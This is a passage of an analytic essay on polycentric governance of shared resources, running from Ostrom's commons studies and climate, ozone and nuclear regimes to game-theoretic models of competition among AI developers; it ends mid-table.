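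A commons can also manage its resource well while treating some users unfairly. In Alicante, another of the long-lived Spanish irrigation communities, farmers needed 1.8 hectares of land to vote in the general assembly, yet 63 percent of the farms were smaller than one hectare. Törbel's winter rule gives more grazing to families with more land. But some of the Philippine irrigation groups began when landless farmers built canals on someone else's dry land in return for the right to farm part of it. Ostrom notes that the users in her long-lived cases did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity, so these cases provide little evidence about how very unequal parties would cooperate.

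Most of the successful groups were also small. Valencia's system covers 16,000 hectares, but farmers there deal mainly with others on the same canal. West Basin had about 500 pumpers, but 19 of them took 85 percent of the water, so a few agreements covered most of the pumping. Nesting lets small groups combine into larger systems, though someone still has to restrain the groups.

Self-government can also be slow. When labour became more expensive in Switzerland, villages that required unanimous consent to change their rules adapted more slowly than the others. In West Basin, nine years passed between the lawsuit and the interim agreement, and seven more before the final judgment. Seawater kept advancing during the first nine years, but slowly enough that most of the basin survived. Groups that face a faster danger, as AI developers may, would need to agree much sooner.

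## Governance by many independent authorities

Cities, water companies, courts and public agencies helped save the groundwater under Los Angeles. At the time, many experts on American cities considered such arrangements a mess. A metropolitan area might contain dozens of cities, counties and special districts with overlapping boundaries, and reformers wanted to merge them into one government.

The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout thought the reformers should first study how these bodies dealt with one another. They argued that many governments could work together as a system, which they called polycentric (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961). A single giant government, nicknamed "Gargantua", could run a harbour or an airport well, but residents might wait two or three years for it to approve a new pavement.

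### What makes a system polycentric

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called many formally independent authorities a system only if they take one another into account, for example by competing, signing contracts or cooperating, and have some way to settle their conflicts. Whether they do so in a particular area is a question of fact.

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, traced the term to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi contrasted order that a commander imposes with order that arises when independent people adjust to one another under general rules. Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article had neglected those rules. Polycentric governance still relies on force, because someone has to enforce the rules. Cities that share a river, for example, need an enforced law about who may dump what in it.

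Decentralisation differs from polycentric governance because a central government that hands out authority can usually take it back. The British Parliament set up the Greater London Council in the 1960s and abolished it in 1986, after years of conflict between the council and the national government.

Federalism protects regional governments through a constitution that divides power between them and the national government. It is one form of polycentric governance, but a polycentric system can also include water districts, courts and private associations whose territories overlap. A federation can become less polycentric if the national government alone decides where its powers end. Vincent Ostrom saw this danger in a 1985 ruling in which the US Supreme Court told the states to rely mainly on national politics, rather than the courts, to protect their powers.

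Independent authorities can also ignore one another, which is fragmentation. A city that makes its factories reduce their smoke puts them at a disadvantage against factories in neighbouring cities, so each city can excuse its own inaction by pointing to the others. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought such cases needed some arrangement that covered the whole problem, with sanctions if necessary, which concedes a good deal to supporters of hierarchical governance.

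### What many authorities can do

One advantage is that different authorities can handle problems of different sizes. A playground matters mostly to one neighbourhood, so the government of a city of three million people is poorly suited to plan it. Smog spreads much further. Pasadena could not control the air that drifted in from elsewhere, so southern California set up county-wide pollution districts, and the state later took a larger role.

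No government's boundaries will fit every problem, but authorities can negotiate with each other when a problem crosses those boundaries. Los Angeles built its first aqueduct alone and required neighbouring towns to join the city to get its water. The towns resented this enough to block any further project on those terms. To bring water from the Colorado River, the cities negotiated through a league they all belonged to and then formed a joint water district.

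Small governments can also buy services they could not produce cheaply themselves. After Lakewood was founded in 1954, it bought most of its services from Los Angeles County. For policing, the county charged a fixed price for each patrol car on continuous duty, including support staff. A city that disliked the service could hire its own officers or look for another supplier, and the county changed how it worked to satisfy its customers. But a city can count patrol cars much more easily than measure safety, so it may have trouble telling whether a cheaper contract is a better one.

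Residents can also move to a place with services and taxes they prefer. This puts some pressure on local officials, though less on behalf of people who cannot afford to move. It does little about smog, since residents would have to leave the whole region to escape it.

Independent authorities can try different solutions at the same time and copy the ones that work, much as the pumpers in Central Basin learned from West Basin. This learning requires results that others can see, and it is safest when a failed trial hurts only the people who chose it.

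Finally, one authority may catch what another misses. Suppose each authority has a 20% chance of missing a danger. If three authorities check independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same faulty test, the second and third add nothing. Adding authorities can also do harm if each checks less carefully because it expects the others to catch mistakes. If each then independently misses 60% of dangers, all three will miss 21.6% of them, compared with 20% for one careful authority.

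### Police in 80 metropolitan areas

Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s also wanted to merge small police departments because they expected large ones to be more efficient. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues at Indiana University tested this, beginning in Indianapolis. They compared suburbs that had their own small departments with similar neighbourhoods just inside the city, and asked residents about crime, how quickly officers came and how well they worked. The small departments generally did better. In Chicago, the researchers compared two poor, mostly Black suburbs with similar city neighbourhoods. Residents of both reported roughly equal service, although the city spent about 14 times as much on policing its neighbourhoods.

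The researchers also studied St. Louis, and others repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. None of these studies found a large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones across several measures in similar neighbourhoods.

A larger study examined which agencies supplied which police services in 80 metropolitan areas. Two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, so there was little of the overlap that worried reformers. The researchers also measured technical efficiency, meaning how much service a department produced with its staff and equipment. In areas with many departments, the most efficient ones produced more from the same resources than the most efficient ones in areas with few.

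For radio communications and crime laboratories, by contrast, areas with only a few suppliers were more efficient. A laboratory needs expensive equipment and can serve many towns, while a patrol officer benefits from knowing a particular street. The studies therefore support a mixture of small and large bodies. Berkes (2002), in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, reached a similar view about shared natural resources, where neither local nor higher-level management works well by itself.

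The researchers matched neighbourhoods carefully, but they could not assign police departments at random. People who choose an independent suburb may differ from their neighbours in ways that affect their ratings of the police. Small departments can also treat residents badly. St. Louis County still had about 90 municipalities in 2014, when a police officer in one of them, Ferguson, killed Michael Brown. Federal investigators later found that Ferguson had used its police and court to raise money, and that Black residents bore most of the burden.

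### A model of local and global punishment

Stabilising the climate, unlike policing streets, is beyond the power of a single town. In *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013) used a mathematical model to study whether local institutions could still help with a global danger.

In the main example, a population of 100 players forms groups of four. If each player starts with 100 units, contributing to the group's protection costs 10. A group is safe if at least three members contribute. Otherwise, every member risks losing 100.

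Some contributors, called punishers, pay another 3 units towards an institution that fines free riders 30 units. A local institution fines the free riders in its group if at least one member is a punisher. A global institution fines every free rider, but only if at least 25 of the 100 players are punishers. The table shows what each kind of player can expect to have left when the risk is 20%.

| | Group is safe | Too few contribute |
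|---|---|---|
| Free rider, no fine | 100 | 80 |
| Contributor | 90 | 70 |
| Punisher | 87 | 67 |
| Free rider who is fined | 70 | 50 |

Without fines, a player gains by contributing only when exactly two others contribute, ending up with 90 units instead of 80. In any other case, contributing loses the player 10 units, so a group in which nobody contributes tends to stay that way. The fine makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do.

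Players tend to copy others who are doing better, and occasionally switch at random. The researchers calculated how often groups would reach safety over the long run.

| Risk of loss | Global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% of groups safe | 56.6% of groups safe |
| 50% | 95.3% of groups safe | 97.6% of groups safe |

Local institutions matter most when the danger seems small. At 50% risk, most groups protect themselves even without an institution, because they have so much to lose.

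Local institutions do better partly because they can start with fewer people. With 24 punishers in the population, the global institution does not exist, but about two-thirds of randomly formed groups have at least one punisher. The global institution is also weakened by its own success. Once it has made everyone contribute, it seems to have nothing left to do, but punishers still pay 3 units for it. Players who contribute without paying for the institution do better than punishers, so the number of punishers drifts below 25 and the fines stop everywhere at once. Local institutions lose members in the same way, but they do not all close at the same time.

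The researchers concluded that many local institutions would work better than one global institution against climate change. But the global institution in their model is weak because, unlike Hobbes's sovereign, who could tax everyone, it depends on voluntary contributions. The model therefore provides little evidence about how local bodies compare with a world authority that already has the power to tax.

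The model also assumes that each group can escape disaster by meeting its own target, whatever other groups do. That might be true of towns that each build a flood wall, but all countries share the same atmosphere. In *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, Bodnar and Salathé (2012) modelled institutions that can punish only over a shorter distance than the damage spreads. They found that the distance over which institutions can punish strongly affects whether a commons survives.

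*Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (Milinski and Marotzke, 2022) reports an experiment with 396 students. Groups of nine had ten rounds to collect €180 together, and if they failed, they had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. The experimenters divided some groups into three teams and paid team members up to €8 each for reaching a team target of €60. These groups collected more than undivided groups, but the undivided groups had no bonus, so the bonus may explain the difference.

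In other sessions, teams could vote to fine another team. They did so about nine times per group, but contributions were no higher than in divided groups without fines. Each fine applied to every member of a team, including those who had paid their fair share, and those members then gave less than similar players in the sessions without fines. This is a reason for caution about punishing a whole country or company for what some of its members do. It does not refute the original model, in which punishers fined individual free riders within their own group.

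Local punishment also brought smaller gains in later models. In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025), groups had eight members and needed six to contribute. With no institutions, the risk had to reach about 76% before half the groups were safe. Local punishment lowered that figure to about 70%, and letting each group's institution vote on whether to reward contributors or punish free riders lowered it to 64%. In *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021), local institutions did best when they only gave rewards.

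### When authorities fail to check one another

New York City and Flint, Michigan, both supplied drinking water under shared city, state and federal authority. *Breaking bad* examines how the same basic structure led to opposite results. In 1997, New York signed an agreement with the state, the federal government and the rural communities around its reservoirs. The city paid for better sewage treatment and farming practices and bought land from willing sellers. This let it avoid building a filtration plant that would have cost billions of dollars. The city had good reason to bargain because federal officials could have required the plant and the rural communities could have fought its land rules in court.

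In Flint, a state-appointed emergency manager switched the city to river water in 2014 to save money. State regulators did not require the treatment that keeps lead from leaching out of old pipes. The elected city council voted in March 2015 to return to the previous supply, but the emergency manager refused. A federal scientist warned about the lead that summer, but the scientist's agency did not issue an emergency order until January 2016. By then, outside researchers had exposed the problem and the city had switched back.

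Flint had several layers of government, but the state controlled both the city's management and the main regulator, so neither could independently check the other. The federal agency could have acted sooner, but left the matter largely to the state. Overlapping authority can let each body assume that another is responsible, unless the rules specify who must act when the usual authority does not.

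Companies can exploit overlapping authority by choosing the most lenient regulator. American lenders could choose among several regulators, some of which depended on fees from the firms they supervised. In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The office also supervised Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. Lenders under stricter regulators also failed, so the office was not the only cause of the crisis.

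The risk of a dangerous product reaching the market depends on how many approvals a company needs. Suppose there are three independent regulators, and each wrongly approves 20% of dangerous products. If a company can apply to all three and needs only one approval, about 49% of dangerous products will get through. If it needs all three approvals, only 0.8% will. But requiring all three also blocks more safe products. If each regulator wrongly rejects 10% of safe products, about 27% of them will fail to get all three approvals.

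Requiring everyone's consent also makes it hard to change the rules. Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel warn that polycentric systems tend to favour small adjustments over large reforms, even when small ones are not enough. Negotiations take staff and time, so wealthy organisations have an advantage because they can take part in all of them. Local officials may also settle their differences in secret to avoid state intervention, which makes it hard for voters to find out who agreed to what.

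### Power and the conditions for success

In Vincent Ostrom's account, a polycentric system lasts only while no single set of decision-makers dominates all the others. It can be hard to tell whether that condition holds from a chart of who has authority over what, because the chart shows only power that comes from laws and constitutions. In a 2019 article on environmental governance, Tiffany Morrison and colleagues distinguished this legal power from two other kinds. One belongs to people who carry out the rules, such as an inspector who decides which breaches to pursue. The other comes from shaping what others think the problem is, as when an industry persuades officials to discuss jobs instead of pollution.

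Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby tried to set out what a polycentric system needs to govern shared natural resources well. They suggested that authorities should exist at several levels, use different kinds of rules and together cover the whole problem. The authorities also need some shared general rules, ways to learn from one another and settle disputes, and people who can hold them to account.

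They then examined fishing on the northern reefs of Palau, in the Pacific, where Carlisle had lived for seven months in 2014. Villages had once governed the reefs largely by themselves, but state and national governments gradually took on more of the work. These governments made rules they lacked the capacity to carry out, and the change risked making people less willing to obey. Adding authorities can therefore leave a resource less protected if the new ones displace a local body that worked.

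*Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the evidence and found both good and bad results. Few of the studies followed a system as it changed, which makes it hard to say why some last and others decay. Morrison followed how the governance of Australia's Great Barrier Reef changed. Between 1975 and 2011, a dense network of national, state, local and international bodies formed to protect the reef. From 2005, economic pressures and deliberate political changes made the network less effective. Most of the bodies and agreements remained in place, so someone who judged the system by counting them could easily have missed the decline.

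## Global resources and dangerous technologies before AI

The Great Barrier Reef lies within one country, whose courts can settle disputes among the bodies that protect it, but no court has that power over countries that share an atmosphere or fear one another's weapons. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) concluded that most of Ostrom's eight principles still hold for global resources and for the risks of new technologies, but that several need rewriting.

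### Which principles survive

A village commons usually has between a few dozen and a few thousand users. They know they are using it, they suffer if it declines, and they can learn from their mistakes because grass and fish recover within a generation. Stern contrasts this with the climate, which billions of people affect without meaning to. Many of those who stand to lose most live far from the largest polluters or are not born yet. Carbon dioxide also affects the climate for at least a thousand years, so people cannot learn from a mistake and then try again.

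| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply to global problems? |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No |
| Rules that fit | Possibly. A 40-year limit on total emissions suits a long-lasting gas better than a target for a single year |
| Collective choice | Yes, but it should include everyone with a stake, and not only the users |
| Monitoring | Yes, but monitors must be independent of the users |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes, though penalties are hard to apply across legal systems |
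| Conflict resolution | Yes, though some of the parties may live in different centuries |
| Recognition | Yes, but higher authorities must also supply knowledge and money |
| Nested enterprises | Yes, if local bodies cannot push their costs onto others |

Monitoring changes the most. Valencia's farmers watched one another well because each suffered if a neighbour took too much water. An oil company knows better than anyone how much it extracts, but it has a reason to underreport it, and most of the harm falls on other people.

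Stern added four principles for global problems. Governments should invest in science, bring scientists together with the people affected, plan to revise the rules, and combine several types of institution. He had few global successes to learn from, so the evidence for his list is weaker than for Ostrom's. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more optimistic about applying lessons from villages to global problems, because the choice between restraint and overuse is similar at both scales. Many of the obstacles Stern described come from having billions of users, whereas a dangerous technology may have only a handful of producers.

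### How efforts add up

Cooperation also depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three possibilities:

- The total counts. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it.
- The best effort counts. Once one laboratory has found a vaccine, a slower laboratory adds little.
- The weakest effort counts. If each landowner on a low island builds a stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch.

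People have the most reason to free ride when only the best effort counts, since each can wait for someone else to succeed. They have the least reason when the weakest effort counts, because anyone who neglects their part of a flood wall floods their own land too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in experiments where players chose in turn. But John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people choose at the same time in a weakest-effort game, and most players soon chose the lowest effort. As in the assurance game, people don't want to build a high wall if their neighbour may build a low one.

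Accidents with a dangerous technology resemble the sea wall, except that the careful parties' efforts still reduce the risk. Suppose ten parties each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the joint risk is about 9.6% a year. If nine of them eliminate their own risk, the joint risk falls to 1% a year. Over a decade, this cuts the chance of a disaster from 63% to 9.6%, but the nine cannot remove the rest unless the tenth party cooperates.

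The least careful party matters more when the parties' risks differ. If nine parties each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and a tenth has a risk of 10%, the joint risk is about 10.8%. Halving the risks of all nine lowers the joint risk only to 10.4%, whereas halving the tenth party's risk lowers it to 5.9%. The careful parties may therefore do better to spend their money helping or pressing the careless one to reduce its risk.

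### Four cases

The damage from ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases depends mainly on total emissions, whereas a single hostile or careless party can do enormous harm with nuclear weapons or genetic engineering.

| | Who could keep others out? | Who monitored? | Who could punish? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone-depleting chemicals** | Producing countries, by refusing to trade with outsiders | A UN secretariat and independent scientists | Treaty members, mainly through trade | Countries ended about 99% of production and use |
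| **Nuclear weapons** | Countries that sold nuclear material and equipment | International inspectors | The UN Security Council and powerful states | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
| **Genetic engineering** | Research funders, at first | Committees at research institutions | Research funders | No confirmed epidemic, but a secret Soviet weapons programme |
| **Greenhouse gases** | Nobody | Mostly governments reporting on themselves | Almost nobody | Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025 |

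### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs and similar chemicals, and by 2009 every country had joined.

Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *Governing the invisible commons*, found that research on local commons would have predicted the failure of efforts to protect the ozone layer. Ozone-depleting chemicals drift across every border, and some stay in the air for centuries, so most of the negotiators would not live to see the ozone layer recover. The large producers in the United States and Europe also shared an interest in blocking a treaty, and there were few enough of them to organise against one.

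The small number of CFC producers helped. DuPont, the largest, had developed substitutes and stood to dominate the market for them if governments restricted CFCs, so it came to support strict rules. But it had developed them partly because it expected regulation. The substitutes cost more than CFCs and would have sold poorly without limits on CFCs. DuPont cut back its research around 1980, when new American regulation looked unlikely, and expanded it again when the prospect of regulation returned.

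The Montreal Protocol also did things that neither DuPont nor the market would have done. It gave developing countries more time to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and created a fund to pay for the switch, run by a committee with seven members from richer countries and seven from poorer ones. Negotiators rated each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, which let them tackle the worst ones first. They also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a producer could not move to one of those countries and sell back to its old customers.

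Epstein and colleagues noted that members had never used the treaty's sanctions against one another, and suggested that graduated sanctions may matter less among nations. That conclusion is doubtful because the trade restrictions exposed any country that stayed out to a penalty. Members often responded to breaches by offering help. When Russia could not stop production by its 1996 deadline, other countries paid to close its factories.

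Independent measurements later revealed a breach that official reports had missed. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

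### Nuclear weapons

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its government proposed a world authority to control the technology. American advisers had reasoned that inspectors could not reliably tell whether a country's nuclear plant was peaceful or military. They wanted an international body to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, so that any such plant run by a country would be evidence of a breach. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation.

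The plan failed over Hobbes's question of who performs first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

Governments later settled for a more limited system. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted the agency's inspections. Inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They focus on enriched uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other, and both are difficult to make.

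Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first looked mainly at sites that governments declared, which let Iraq hide a weapons programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries then accepted broader inspections. Punishment has been harder to improve. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can block a response. States may also act on their own. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

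President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections are part of the reason, but bomb material is also expensive and hard to produce, and American protection gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Because these factors operated together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

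The treaty did much less to restrain countries that already had the bomb. The world's arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, largely because of the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The more dangerous experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

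The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their funding, and committees at each institution reviewed proposed experiments. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, treated two patients abroad with modified DNA without his university's approval, and the institutes withdrew some of his grants. Local governments made rules too. Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some of the research at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed it, then adopted its own safety law in 1977.

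*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a tension between learning enough about a technology to know which rules it needs and keeping enough control to impose them. The scientists at Asilomar acted when they knew little about the danger but control was still easy because few laboratories could do the work and many depended on the same funders. Officials relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than the scientists had feared.

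Nobody has conclusively traced an epidemic to genetic engineering, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked if most of the experiments were never very dangerous. The rules also covered only people who wanted to do research openly. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then built a huge secret programme that engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

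Commercial suppliers make DNA to order. Many large ones check orders for dangerous sequences under a voluntary code, but a malicious buyer needs to find only one supplier that doesn't.

### Why climate agreements stay weak

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level. The protocol was originally designed to cover 63% of global emissions, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*. The United States had withdrawn, and emissions were growing fastest in countries without targets. Canada also withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

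The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly two-thirds more than in 1990.

Nordhaus (2015) explains in *Climate Clubs* why voluntary agreements stay small or require little. A simplified version of his model has ten identical countries. Each unit of emissions that one country cuts is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so the next unit costs about *q*. A country acting alone stops at 1 unit, because further cuts cost it more than it gains. If *m* countries maximize their combined net benefit, each cuts *m* units, so in a group of all ten, each would cut 10.

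The table shows what a member gains after costs, and what it would gain by leaving. Countries outside the group cut 1 unit each, and the remaining members adjust their cuts when a country leaves.

| Members | Cut by each member | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Two countries will stay together, and a third is indifferent about joining them, but a group of four will not last. All ten countries do far better together than acting alone, when each gains 9.5, but each has an incentive to leave the full group. If they form five pairs, each country cuts 2 units, only a fifth of the best amount. Real countries differ in size, and Nordhaus estimates that without cooperation they would make about 12% of the effort that is best for the world.

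### Local action and its limits

Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, argued that waiting for a global agreement was unreasonable because reducing emissions also has local benefits. Insulation lowers a family's heating bill, and cleaner power and transport improve a city's air. When Berkeley, California, offered $1.5 million in loans for solar panels, to be repaid through property taxes, homeowners applied for the full amount within ten minutes.

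If each unit a country cuts in the ten-country example brings it an extra benefit of 2 from cleaner air at home, a country acting alone would cut 3 units instead of 1, but the best amount for the world would also rise, from 10 to 12. Local benefits can therefore get countries to start cutting, but most of the gap between what they do alone and what is best for the world remains unless those benefits are very large.

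Ostrom acknowledged that existing local efforts fell well short of what climate scientists thought necessary. A city or region with strict rules may also drive factories to places without them, which moves the emissions instead of reducing them. But she pointed out that global schemes can go wrong too. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could buy credits from projects that reduced emissions in poorer ones. Credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas from refrigerant factories, became so profitable that manufacturers made more of the gas to destroy it. The credits sold for €4.7 billion, while preventing the emissions would have cost about €100 million.

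### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposed that countries willing to charge a minimum price for carbon form a club and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the ten-country example, a tariff that cost an outsider more than 31.5 would keep all ten in the club. He calculated that a fairly low tariff would attract most countries as long as the carbon price did not exceed about $50 a tonne. Members would also have a reason to impose the tariff, because a small one can benefit the countries that charge it, though that benefit could disappear if outsiders retaliated.

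No government has tried this version. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other products for the emissions from making them. This protects European factories from competitors that pay nothing for their pollution. But it gives other governments only a limited reason to adopt a carbon price, because most of their emissions don't come from making exports to Europe.

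*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models a club in which a small first group sets a high carbon price and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In the model, the first group consists of only the United States and the European Union, but the world cuts emissions about four and a half times as much as it would without coordination. This result depends on American leadership, which looks unlikely while the United States is outside the Paris Agreement.

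### Cheap solar power

Cheap substitutes have begun to change the climate problem, as they did the ozone problem. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Germany had helped create a mass market by guaranteeing high prices for solar power, and Chinese manufacturers, with state support, then expanded production and drove costs down. No global authority ordered these efforts, so they fit the argument in *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* that independent experiments help everyone learn.

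Solar panels make it easier for a country to burn less coal, but they do not shut existing coal plants or replace fuel in aircraft. Fossil fuels also have far more producers and uses than CFCs did, and many of their producers, unlike DuPont, have no substitute to sell.

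## Competitive pressure among AI developers

Frontier AI developers, like the makers of CFCs, are few enough to negotiate with one another. Several of their leaders called for a slowdown in 2026, but each company still fears that slowing down alone would let a rival overtake it.

### A shared margin of safety

These companies share a margin of safety, the gap between what the most capable models can do and what safety research and public institutions can handle. For example, a model that can find flaws in power stations' software is less dangerous if the stations have already fixed them. A company that releases such a model too early puts everyone at risk, including its competitors.

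The safety margin in AI development resembles a common-pool resource. Any company with enough chips and skilled staff can use it up, and what one company uses is no longer available to the others. Safety research restores the margin over time, much as breeding restores a fish stock.

Every catch in a fishery adds to the damage, but if the danger from AI depends mainly on the most capable model, a trailing company adds little danger until it takes the lead. A developer also has more to lose than one of Hardin's herders, who bears only a fraction of the harm from an extra animal. An AI catastrophe could destroy the company that caused it, which gives the company a selfish reason for restraint.

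Other differences make restraint harder. Unlike a cheat in the token game, a leading AI company can build on an earlier gain. It can spend its profits on more chips and use its best models to speed up research, so a single breach of an agreement might decide the race. Breaches are also easier to hide. Farmers in Valencia could see a neighbour open a gate too early, but a company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months before outsiders learn what the model can do.

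AI developers also have less time to learn from mistakes than villagers who share a pasture, where overgrazed grass can grow back. AI companies release stronger models every few months, and an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and makes the qualitative judgement that conditions for cooperation are less favourable for AI on most of eight dimensions.

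### Early models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and decides once how careful to be, so it cannot respond to what the others do. Caution slows a team down, but the less careful the winner is, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. The danger also rises when teams know more about their own and one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to drop precautions.

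In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2022), Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni treated AI ethics guidelines as a social dilemma in which each developer does better by ignoring the guidelines, although all would do better if everyone followed them. In their model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. The results suggest that cooperation is most likely when groups are small, cooperating requires little sacrifice, and members think failure is likely. Small groups and a high perceived risk also made cooperation more likely in Vasconcelos and colleagues' model of climate cooperation.

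### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Their model has four main parts:

- **Capability.** Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing.
- **Frontier.** The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.
- **Safety threshold.** This is the highest capability that safety work can handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot change.
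- **Disaster hazard.** The hazard is the rate at which disaster threatens, so a hazard of 2% means roughly a 2% chance per year. It is zero until the frontier passes the threshold, and it may rise as the frontier moves further beyond it.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits in proportion to

e^(α*A* − β*B*).

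At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by α per year, and its rival's progress lowers them by β per year. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Pacing means keeping the frontier at the safety threshold, so that both firms advance at speed *g* and face no danger.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold and discount future profits by 10% a year. Their profits grow by 4% a year if both race. Safety advances at half of full speed, so profits grow by only 2% a year if both pace. An income that grows forever is worth its current yearly amount divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. Pacing is therefore worth

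1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 years of current profits.

If the hazard *h* is the same at every point above the threshold, it works like an additional discount, because each year's profits may never arrive. Racing together is worth

1 / (0.10 − 0.04 + *h*) = 1 / (0.06 + *h*).

| Hazard while racing | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 |
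| 2% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| 5% | 9.1 | 12.5 |

Once the hazard exceeds 2%, both firms do better if they both pace. Hardin's herders would also do better if they all held back, but they still overgraze. Whether pacing can last depends on how much a firm gains by abandoning it.

### When pacing can last

Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs. When the hazard is constant, the lower one is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)α. In the example, α − β is 4%, so the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 4%, or 2%. The upper cutoff depends on α itself. If α is 8% and β is 4%, it is 0.5 × 8%, or 4%.

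| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| From 2% to 4% | Either racing or pacing |
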